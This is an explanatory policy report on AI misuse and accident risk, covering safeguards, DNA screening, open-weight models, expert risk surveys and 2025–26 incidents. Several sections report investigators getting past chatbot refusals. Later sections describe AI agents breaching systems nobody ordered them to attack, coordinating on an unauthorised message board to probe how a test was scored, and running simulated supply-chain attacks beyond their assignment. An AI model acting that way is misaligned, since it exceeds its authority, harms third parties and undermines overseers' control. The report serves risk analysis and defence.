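The most useful study would test persuasion on people who aren't paid to listen. A lawful political campaign could randomly choose half of a large group of voters and offer them a conversation with its chatbot, openly identified as AI. A separate organisation would then survey both halves a week later and again after six months. The analysis would have to include everyone who received the offer, even those who ignored it, because low acceptance is a large part of the sceptics' case. Detecting a difference of one percentage point in support for a candidate would take about 39,000 responses from each half.

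Researchers cannot ethically run a covert swarm of fake accounts, but platforms know which users saw posts from fake accounts that they later removed. If platforms shared those records with the users' consent, researchers could compare how opinions changed among exposed and unexposed people, as they did for the Russian campaign of 2016. They could also show a mixture of genuine and fake recordings to a new sample of the public every year. If only belief in the fakes fell, that would mean people were adapting. If belief in the genuine recordings fell just as fast, society would be losing a way to settle disputes about facts, even if no single fake had fooled many people.

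## Do safeguards and limits on access hold misuse down?

Someone who wants to use AI for a serious attack usually has to open an account, get useful answers and avoid notice. For a biological weapon, they also need genetic material. Each step gives somebody a chance to stop them. Companies that use every safeguard they know of can make their models very hard to misuse. But some companies do much less, and most safeguards stop working once anyone can download the model.

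### Accounts, refusals and filters

Almost anyone can open an ordinary chatbot account, so companies reserve strict identity checks for the riskiest abilities. OpenAI applied such checks to Astra's advanced cyber functions. Hindustan Times reports that in September 2026 Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists fuller access to its models. There seem to be no public figures on how often the wrong person passes these checks.

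Vetting also reduces the harm that filters do to honest users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launched with filters that blocked many ordinary biology questions, and an update in August cut these false blocks by about 85 per cent. If one biology question in a million came from a would-be attacker and a filter wrongly blocked 1 per cent of honest questions, it would block about 10,000 honest questions for every malicious one asked. After an 85 per cent cut, it would still block 1,500, some of them from people working on vaccines.

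In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested the protections on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Its staff asked two of the chatbots for help with an imaginary bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electricity grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), all four platforms applied safeguards such as refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that outside experts thought the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect.

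GAO's test is good evidence that determined people could get past the protections on leading models that spring. It is much weaker evidence about uplift, the advantage AI gives over other resources, because the investigators filled out the plans with outside sources and their own experience. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that some answers contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. Anthropic questioned whether AI had offered any advantage over an internet search, and GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful. OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and reported more refusals and safer answers, but GAO did not independently verify this in its report.

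Safeguards against helping with bombings may also be weaker than those against helping with biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) notes that the US government's agreements with AI companies on testing models before release cover cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It found no plans to measure systematically how models respond to requests for help with terrorism.

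Safeguards also differ between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which presents tests of several companies' models, reports that some defences are hardened while others fail quickly and cheaply. Someone refused by one model could therefore look for another that helps.

### Watching accounts over time

Monitoring lets a company close an account because of its whole history, even if each answer looked harmless.

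In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, finds Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 encouraging. Anthropic described several attempts to use its models for biological research that could have had harmful uses, and said it had disrupted each one. These cases show that monitoring can work, but not how often it fails, because a company can report only the attempts it notices.

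Other evidence suggests that monitoring can act late or fail. One company in the GAO test suspended an investigator's account only after testing ended. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to improve its weapons, tactics and security. Former members may exaggerate or misremember, and the interviews cannot establish how much AI helped. No attack they described reached the mass-casualty level that AI companies warn about. But if the accounts are roughly right, monitoring failed for a long time to stop one of the world's deadliest terrorist groups from using these systems.

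### Screening orders for DNA

An attacker with a good plan for a biological weapon still needs materials. Laboratories often buy synthetic DNA online, and some have benchtop machines that make it. A supplier can check each order for dangerous sequences and find out who the customer is. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, these checks work whether the plan came from an AI or from somewhere else.

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace nucleic acid screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private companies began working to prevent misuse. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, calls voluntary screening "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win business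 from one that screens.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued stricter rules on buying synthetic DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To qualify, suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must normally block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

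A lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal research grant, so the rules affect such a person only if suppliers screen all their customers, which the policy encourages but does not require. NTI wants Congress to close this gap by combining two pending bills into one law that covers every supplier. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening.

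Kevin Esvelt and Drew Endy of Stanford University both welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA as a start, though Endy doubts that NIST will get enough money to carry them out. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the rules leave out the many benchtop machines already in use (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The rules also apply only in the United States. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that they may still spread, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them.

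In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that screening software missed many proteins of concern that AI had redesigned. After updates, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The team tested the designs only on computers. The software also offers no protection when a supplier does not use it.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent figure applied to the suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. That would be a serious obstacle for someone who could not tell which suppliers were careless, and Monrad and colleagues want policies that keep this hard to tell.

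### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, planners imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. In October 2026, the computer scientist Stephen Casper and his colleagues published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* through the Belfer Center. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and it ends with nine falsifiable predictions. The team counts an attack as major if it passes roughly the threshold in some frontier AI laws: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

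Casper predicts that a very large attack will probably involve an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, he explains that the developer of a closed model controls all access to it. The developer can leave hazardous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse, screen its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts. Casper considers these measures strong together, though not perfect.

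The developer of an open-weight model can do the first two but cannot monitor the model's use on other people's computers. Casper says that retraining such a model to stop refusing costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that some 15,000 altered models are already available online. CSIS expects terrorist groups to rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open-source tools instead of developing their own frontier systems.

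The table below gives invented numbers for 1,000 would-be attackers taking three routes. The last column uses the 72 per cent detection rate implied by the 2030 targets.

| Model they use | Left after account checks | Left after refusals and filters | Left after monitoring | Left after DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, well protected | 500 | 100 | 20 | 6 |
| Closed, poorly protected | 800 | 560 | 448 | 125 |
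| Open-weight | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 280 |

If all 1,000 attackers could choose freely, they would do best with the open-weight model, and the protections on the two closed models would stop nobody. Those protections still matter if the closed models are more capable, because attackers then have to use a weaker one. The table also treats the barriers as independent, but a skilled person who gets past one is more likely to get past the next.

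Investigators could test Casper's prediction by finding out which model an attacker had used. They would need to define "poorly protected" beforehand, since any closed model that had helped with a massacre would look poorly protected afterwards. The definition matters because all four chatbots in the GAO tests gave help with imaginary attacks, even though they came from large companies with several kinds of safeguard.

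Leaving hazardous material out of training may be the best protection for an open-weight model, because a user cannot simply switch it off. Kyle O'Brien, Casper and others tried this in 2025 with a fairly small model. Removing texts on dual-use biology did little harm to its general abilities, and the model resisted extensive later training on such material. It is uncertain whether this would work as well for a much larger model.

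### How much warning the lag gives

Open-weight models usually gain an ability some time after the best closed ones. Casper put the lag at about six months, and so expected an open-weight model to match the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had found an average lag of about three months, and AISI had put it at four to eight months that December.

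The lag is useful because it gives society warning. When testers find that a closed model can do something dangerous, they know that people outside the developer's control will probably be able to do it before long. Governments and companies can use the time to repair software, tighten controls on materials or stock up on protective equipment. The table compares the time some preparations take with a six-month lag.

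| Preparation | Time needed | Finished within six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a known flaw on a well-run network | Days or weeks | Yes |
| The FBI's campaign to help organisations protect themselves | 90 days | Yes |
| US rules on DNA screening, from presidential order to full effect | 29 months | No |
| GCHQ's AI-powered national defence system | Perhaps five years | No |

Software owners can do a lot with six months' warning, but a government that starts work on biological defences only after a dangerous closed model appears will probably be too late. The new DNA rules, which the president ordered in May 2025, will have taken almost five times as long as that six-month warning to come into full effect.

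The warning can also be shorter than the lag between closed and open-weight models. If testers need four months to discover what a closed model can do, a six-month lag leaves only two months of warning. If thieves copy the model's weights, there may be no warning. On the other hand, open-weight models can be further behind the frontier in real laboratories and networks than general tests suggest. The warning depends on the lag for the dangerous ability itself, which could be longer or shorter than the average.

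### Preparing for an attack that gets through

Some defences work even after safeguards and limits on access have all failed. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one.

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with this aim. According to the official text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has promised another £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Because the companies have mostly promised their own services, their contributions will help less than cash would in paying for laboratories and staff.

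Early detection could make a large difference. If an outbreak doubled every week, finding it three weeks sooner would mean an eighth as many cases when the response began. The lab has not yet shown that AI can detect outbreaks that much sooner. People would still have to collect samples from clinics, airports or sewage and act on the results.

### Fewer attackers or fewer masters?

Keeping the strongest models closed makes them harder for small groups to get, but leaves a few companies and governments in control of them. Releasing the weights makes the models available to everyone, including defenders and terrorists.

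The case for restriction rests on the fact that nobody can take back a release. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that the weights of the top open-weight models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that no one can reliably verify that others have deleted their copies. A developer that withholds a model by mistake can still release it the next year, and vetted scientists and security teams could have access in the meantime, so waiting for better evidence seems a small sacrifice.

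Defenders can need an unrestricted model quickly, though. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help examine more than 17,000 records of the attackers' actions. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that commercial models refused because the evidence looked like an attack. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own computers, which also kept sensitive material inside the company. Hugging Face still recommended safeguards on hosted models, and it recommended that defenders have a vetted model they can run themselves as a fallback.

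That episode is a strong argument for giving defenders access before an emergency, but a weaker one for giving everyone access, since a vetting scheme could have supplied the same help. However, a small hospital, a foreign laboratory or a critic of the government might not qualify under such a scheme, and the people running it would control a resource that others cannot do without. Exclusive access to the strongest models could also enable a small group to carry out a coup. Supporters of openness can therefore answer that a mistaken restriction may also be irreversible, if those who hold the models use them to stay in power.

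Restricting access is probably easier to justify in biology than in computer security. Millions of organisations have to defend their networks, and no company could vet them all quickly. Far fewer people need help with dangerous pathogens, and most of them work for institutions that can vouch for them. Restricting hazardous biological knowledge therefore hinders defenders less, and the worst outcome it might prevent is deadlier. Developers could leave that knowledge out of many models and release them openly, so preventing pandemics would not require a few companies to control everything else AI can do.

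How long a restriction lasts also matters. A six-month delay gives defenders time to prepare without creating a permanent elite, as long as the leading companies cannot use those months to automate AI research and pull far ahead.

### Findings that should change policy

Companies could hire outside teams to act like attackers for several months, then publish how many of the teams were caught and how soon. With proper privacy protections, they could also check whether people banned by one company reappear at another. If most of those people gave up or failed, that would strengthen the case for strict safeguards and restricted access. So would a laboratory trial in which a new closed model helped beginners much more than any open-weight model did.

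The case for releasing model weights would be stronger than the case for withholding them if serious attackers already had equally capable models, because withholding would then mainly delay defenders. Researchers could test how much open weights help defenders by giving some small organisations an open-weight model and others only hosted models, then comparing how quickly each group repaired its systems and recovered from staged attacks.

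Money should go first to defence if the lag for dangerous abilities falls well below the time that preparations take. NIST's tests of suppliers will give an early indication for biology. If most suppliers fail to catch dangerous orders in 2028, governments will need to rely more on vaccines and early detection, because neither restricting nor releasing models would make up for letting anyone buy the materials.

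## How misuse and accidents compare in expert estimates and in the record

If a government has £100 million to spend on either screening DNA orders or keeping AI agents under control, the better choice depends partly on whether misuse or accidents are the greater danger. In the most detailed recent survey, experts considered a catastrophe about as likely from one as from the other, though the threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 have been too small to show whether the experts were right.

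### The Delphi study of 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. Its 272 participants came from 37 countries and worked on AI risk, mostly in universities and other research organisations. Of the 24 subdomains in Slattery and colleagues' database, they rated those they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030.

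The experts made their estimates twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that these bodies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average chance of a catastrophe, the highest level.

| Risk | No new measures (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures | Experts claiming relevant knowledge |
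|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% | 71 |

Saeri and colleagues say the figure for misalignment falls by eight percentage points to 9 per cent with new measures, which implies about 17 per cent without them. The 7 per cent figure for false information comes from PPC Land.

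The category "weapons and cyberattacks" is closest to pure misuse, and "misalignment" is closest to pure accident. Their averages differ by about four points, but the interval for weapons and cyberattacks extends about six points either way, so the study does not show that one is more likely than the other to cause a catastrophe.

Different groups of experts also rated the two categories. People may specialise in a danger because it worries them, so the gap could reflect differences between the raters as easily as differences between the risks. One question avoids this problem because all the experts saw the whole list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent. PPC Land gives 18 per cent for misalignment, though it wrongly names fraud as the leading concern. But experts worried about uncontrollable AI could have chosen dangerous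 capabilities instead, which got 21.6 per cent.

On average, the experts expected pragmatic measures to cut the chance of catastrophe by similar amounts, about 43 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and 47 per cent for misalignment. That is modest evidence against the idea that ordinary defences can contain misuse while misalignment is almost impossible to prevent. However, Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the measures only briefly, so one expert may have pictured a new law and another better software.

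### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

In the study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, a blackout across several countries or the collapse of democracy worldwide. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told the experts to judge by the most severe kind of harm, so meeting one criterion was enough. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", which leaves out the ways to reach the threshold without killing anyone.

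The experts judged harm over five years, and the question did not limit it to a single event. An expert who added up separate losses would therefore reach the $100 billion threshold at $20 billion a year, slightly less than Americans reported losing to all internet crime in 2025. Saeri and colleagues had first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after testing the survey because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. After the change, no level covered losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, so an expert who expected a cyberattack three times as costly as NotPetya had to choose between "severe" and "catastrophic".

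The power centralisation category covers AI-driven concentration of wealth as well as power, so its 18 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of a dictatorship. One expert supported a rating by pointing out that ten companies now make up about 38 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to PPC Land. That figure reflects share prices and is weak evidence of whether soldiers would obey someone who seized power illegally.

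The "dangerous capabilities" category covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and technical failures, so its figure cannot support either side of the argument about misuse and accidents. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helped to make a biological weapon could belong both in this category and in "weapons and cyberattacks". Adding the two figures would therefore count some disasters twice. The "false information" category covers only what AI systems spread inadvertently, and deliberate propaganda belongs to a separate category.

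An average can also hide how much people disagree. If 64 of the 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks had said 5 per cent and the other 20 had said 72 per cent, the average would still be 21 per cent. Saeri and colleagues report sharp disagreement about the chance of a catastrophe, especially from misalignment, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical record. Some experts thought a misaligned system could quickly become catastrophic, while others doubted that AI had goals at all.

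The estimates may be too high. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, even with pragmatic measures. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 71 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated, but few people would say the measures were working if they believed the chance was that high. The panel also gave environmental harm from AI a 17 per cent chance of becoming catastrophic without new measures, about the same as misalignment.

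The experts specialised in AI risk but had no record of accurate forecasts, and some had nominated themselves. They also answered before the 2026 breaches by AI agents, which might have raised their estimates for misalignment. Saeri and colleagues note that many official risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. Engineers use records of earlier failures to apply such limits to dams, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes.

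### Earlier surveys and a forecasting tournament

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett used the highest threshold in their *Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios* (2021). They asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the likelihood of five explanations: three forms of losing control of AI, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse outside such a war. Respondents rated no explanation as clearly more likely than the others, and most had little confidence in their answers. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT, but it shows that experts already disagreed at that time.

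In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked a broader group of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about specific concerns. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that 86 per cent thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The figure was 73 per cent for dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked lower than all three.

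These answers suggest that misuse worried AI researchers more than misalignment did. They do not show that the researchers thought misuse was more likely to cause a catastrophe, because a harm can deserve concern for being common even if it is not deadly. For example, deepfakes were already circulating in 2023, and a respondent could be extremely concerned about them without expecting them to cause any deaths.

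The Forecasting Research Institute obtained much lower figures in a 2022 tournament, in which participants debated their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. They estimated the chance that, by 2030, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within a five-year period. AI experts gave a median of 0.35 per cent, and forecasters with strong records gave 0.01 per cent. The participants considered AI as a whole, so their answers do not separate misuse from accidents, but they help show how much the Delphi figures depend on the threshold.

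### How far the threshold explains the gap

The Delphi panel's estimate of 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks is 60 times the tournament experts' estimate for all AI, but the tournament's threshold in deaths was about 800 times as high. To see whether the higher threshold could account for the gap, suppose that the whole 21 per cent refers to events with more than a million deaths, and that the probability of an event falls at a steady rate as the death toll rises.

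The computer scientist Aaron Clauset's statistical studies imply that wars become about 3.4 times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, and terrorist attacks about 24 times rarer. Between one million and 800 million deaths, the war rate would reduce the 21 per cent estimate to about 0.6 per cent, and the terrorism rate would reduce it to about 0.002 per cent. Both tournament figures lie between these results, so the difference in death thresholds could explain the entire gap.

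The difference in thresholds may not explain the whole gap. Much of the Delphi figure probably refers to money or damaged institutions, and the tournament took place three years earlier, when AI was much weaker. Estimates also depend on who answers, since the tournament's experts and forecasters used the same threshold and still differed 35-fold. Some people give a high number even when the threshold is high. Capital FM (2026) reports that a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

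The threshold can change which danger ranks first, because attackers may run out of money, materials or accomplices, while a system beyond human control might keep acquiring resources. The next table starts from the Delphi figures, treated as estimates of deaths. It uses the illustrative assumption that each tenfold increase in deaths makes misuse one-fifth as likely and misalignment half as likely.

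| Deaths above | Chance from misuse | Chance from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 21% | 17% |
| 10 million | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| 100 million | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 1 billion | 0.2% | 2.1% |

In the table, misuse is slightly more likely than misalignment to kill a million people, but misalignment is about ten times as likely to kill a billion. Two people could therefore accept every number and still disagree about which danger deserves more money. This reversal depends on the assumed rates. Someone who expects misuse to take the form of an engineered pandemic might assume, as Bostrom's reasoning about death tolls implies, that its probability falls more slowly than misalignment's as the number of deaths rises.

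A better survey would ask the same experts about deliberate and unintended harm, with separate questions about a million deaths, a billion deaths and $100 billion in losses. It would also divide dangerous capabilities by whether anyone meant to cause the harm. Experts would still be guessing about unprecedented events, but the comparison would not depend on which experts rated which category.

### Reported misuse in 2025 and 2026

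Nobody keeps an overall count of AI misuse. Police count complaints, charities count images, and AI companies count the cases they choose to publish. Americans reported losing $893 million to AI-related crime in 2025, the largest reported sum. Government hackers have also used AI for espionage, for example in the GTG-1002 campaign.

According to Capital FM, Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible were suspected state-backed groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. The cases ranged from fake dating apps to the surveillance of dissidents. Six involved software for conventional weapons, such as missiles and armed drones, and five involved biological research that could have supported weapons development.

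Only one case of misuse involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models, the company's most powerful, and in that case a competitor used Claude's answers to train another model. This could be because restrictions on those models worked, fewer people had access to them, or weaker models were good enough for most misusers. Whatever the reason, the report contains little evidence about what malicious people could do with the best AI.

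The biological cases are also less clear-cut than the word "misuse" suggests. Anthropic blocked the scientists involved, but work like theirs can have both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic's Jacob Klein called the situation "incredibly nuanced" and said that nobody was announcing a plan to kill everybody. Google described a more explicit attempt the same week, when someone asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making biological weapons. Such a request is evidence of a dangerous interest, but not of the ability to act on an answer.

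In his October interview with the Harvard Gazette, Casper said there had been no major biological or chemical terrorism incident involving AI. But he cited an attack in India in which people had consulted AI models about harmful chemicals, and he thought trends pointed to a credible risk of a major attack within a year or two, "if not now".

### Breaches that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI agents from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also broke into hundreds of systems that nobody had told them to attack, according to the Harvard Gazette. The systems belonged to Australian and American companies and public bodies.

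The best-documented case began in July, when some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing how well they could hack. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

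On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. This looks more like an ordinary mistake than the Hugging Face case does, because the company had misconfigured the tests in a way that exposed real organisations.

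AISI has observed similar behaviour in a simulation, where it could do no damage. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes how a pre-release version of the model attacked targets outside its assignment through software those targets relied on. Nobody had asked it to, though AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

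That more than fourfold increase may have occurred because Astra was more inclined to exceed its instructions, or because it was better at finishing attacks that both models attempted. AISI could distinguish between these explanations by counting attempts as well as completed attacks. The second would still be worrying, because it would mean that the same tendency becomes more dangerous as models become more capable.

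### Damage, intent and detection

The table compares some of the main cases. The first three are misuse or suspected misuse, and nobody ordered the harm in the others.

| Case | Reported harm | What people wanted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related crime reported in the United States, 2025 | $893 million | Mostly money | Complaints from victims |
| ARTEX attacks, 2026 | At least 162 break-ins | Data and access | Investigations, including the FBI's |
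| Biological research with Claude, 2025–26 | None reported | Unclear | Anthropic's monitoring |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Break-in at one company | A test of hacking skills | Hugging Face's disclosure |
| Anthropic's test breaches, April–July 2026 | Three organisations breached | A test of hacking skills | Anthropic's disclosure |
| AISI's simulation, September 2026 | None, because it was simulated | A test of hacking skills | Direct observation |

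Deliberate misuse has done more measurable damage so far. Fraud alone accounts for hundreds of millions of dollars, while there seem to be no public estimates of the cost of the breaches that agents carried out without orders. The numbers of break-ins are closer, with hundreds of systems in the agents' breaches and at least 162 in the ARTEX attacks. But one organisation can have many systems, and criminals who break in usually try to steal or sell something, whereas the agents at Hugging Face were after information about a test.

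The raw numbers also don't account for how many opportunities there were for each kind of harm. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, so even a small dishonest minority can commit thousands of frauds. The breaches that no one ordered came from the agents of four companies, often during tests. If companies gave millions of customers equally capable agents, accidents could become much more common, even if each agent were safer than the ones in the tests.

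The intentions behind these cases are often less clear than the labels suggest. OpenAI wanted its agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. A scientist whom Anthropic blocked may have wanted to cure a disease. The totals depend on whether such cases count as misuse or accidents. If the five biological cases in Anthropic's misuse report turned out to be careless research, the report's most alarming cases would no longer count as misuse.

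Accidents should be easier to reconstruct because developers can keep complete records of what their agents do, but developers don't always notice accidents quickly. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026, three days after the attack ended, and OpenAI took until 20 July to establish that its own agents were probably responsible. Developers also have a commercial reason not to disclose accidents that no victim has noticed.

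Misuse is harder to count than accidents because the people responsible try to hide it and some of them use open-weight models that no developer can monitor. For example, if half of all accidents became public but only a tenth of all misuse did, equal numbers of published cases would mean that misuse was five times as common.

### Why small incidents are a poor guide to extreme ones

Insurers often estimate yearly losses by multiplying the number of incidents by the average loss from each. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from such a model and explain why it is hard to apply to advanced AI. An insurer has to know what could go wrong before estimating the loss, and there may be possible AI disasters that no one has thought of. The "Lucretius problem" is their name for the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones.

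Two imaginary worlds show how a short record can mislead. Each has 100 AI incidents a year. In the first world, every incident costs $1 million. In the second, one incident in 1,000 costs $100 billion and the rest cost $1 million. The expected yearly loss is $100 million in the first world and about $10 billion in the second. But there is about a 90 per cent chance that the second world will go a given year without an extreme incident, and an observer could not tell the two worlds apart from that year's record.

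More years of data would help if the danger stayed the same, but each new model can change how often incidents happen and how much harm they cause. For misuse, the people involved may change too. Most known misusers want money, information or control over a population, and need their victims alive. Researchers can learn almost nothing from thousands of such cases about the rare person who wants mass death, because that person might never have committed fraud or run a propaganda campaign.

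The record of accidents has a different weakness. Engineers could cut off the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but in the worst scenarios the system prevents people from doing so. Each smaller failure gives developers a chance to improve their safeguards, which is a reason for hope if the same safeguards work on stronger systems. MIRI argues that they might not, because a system capable of seizing power could behave well until it had a real opportunity. A long run of contained accidents would be consistent with the safeguards either working or failing on stronger systems.

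Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed accounts of disasters that have not happened and a separate group of insurance specialists estimate their likelihood and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from an imagined radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, in a scenario that specifies the street corner and wind direction. Separating the groups matters because people who invent a vivid disaster may overestimate its likelihood. The method could also lower some estimates, since a frightening idea may look much less plausible when someone has to describe every step.
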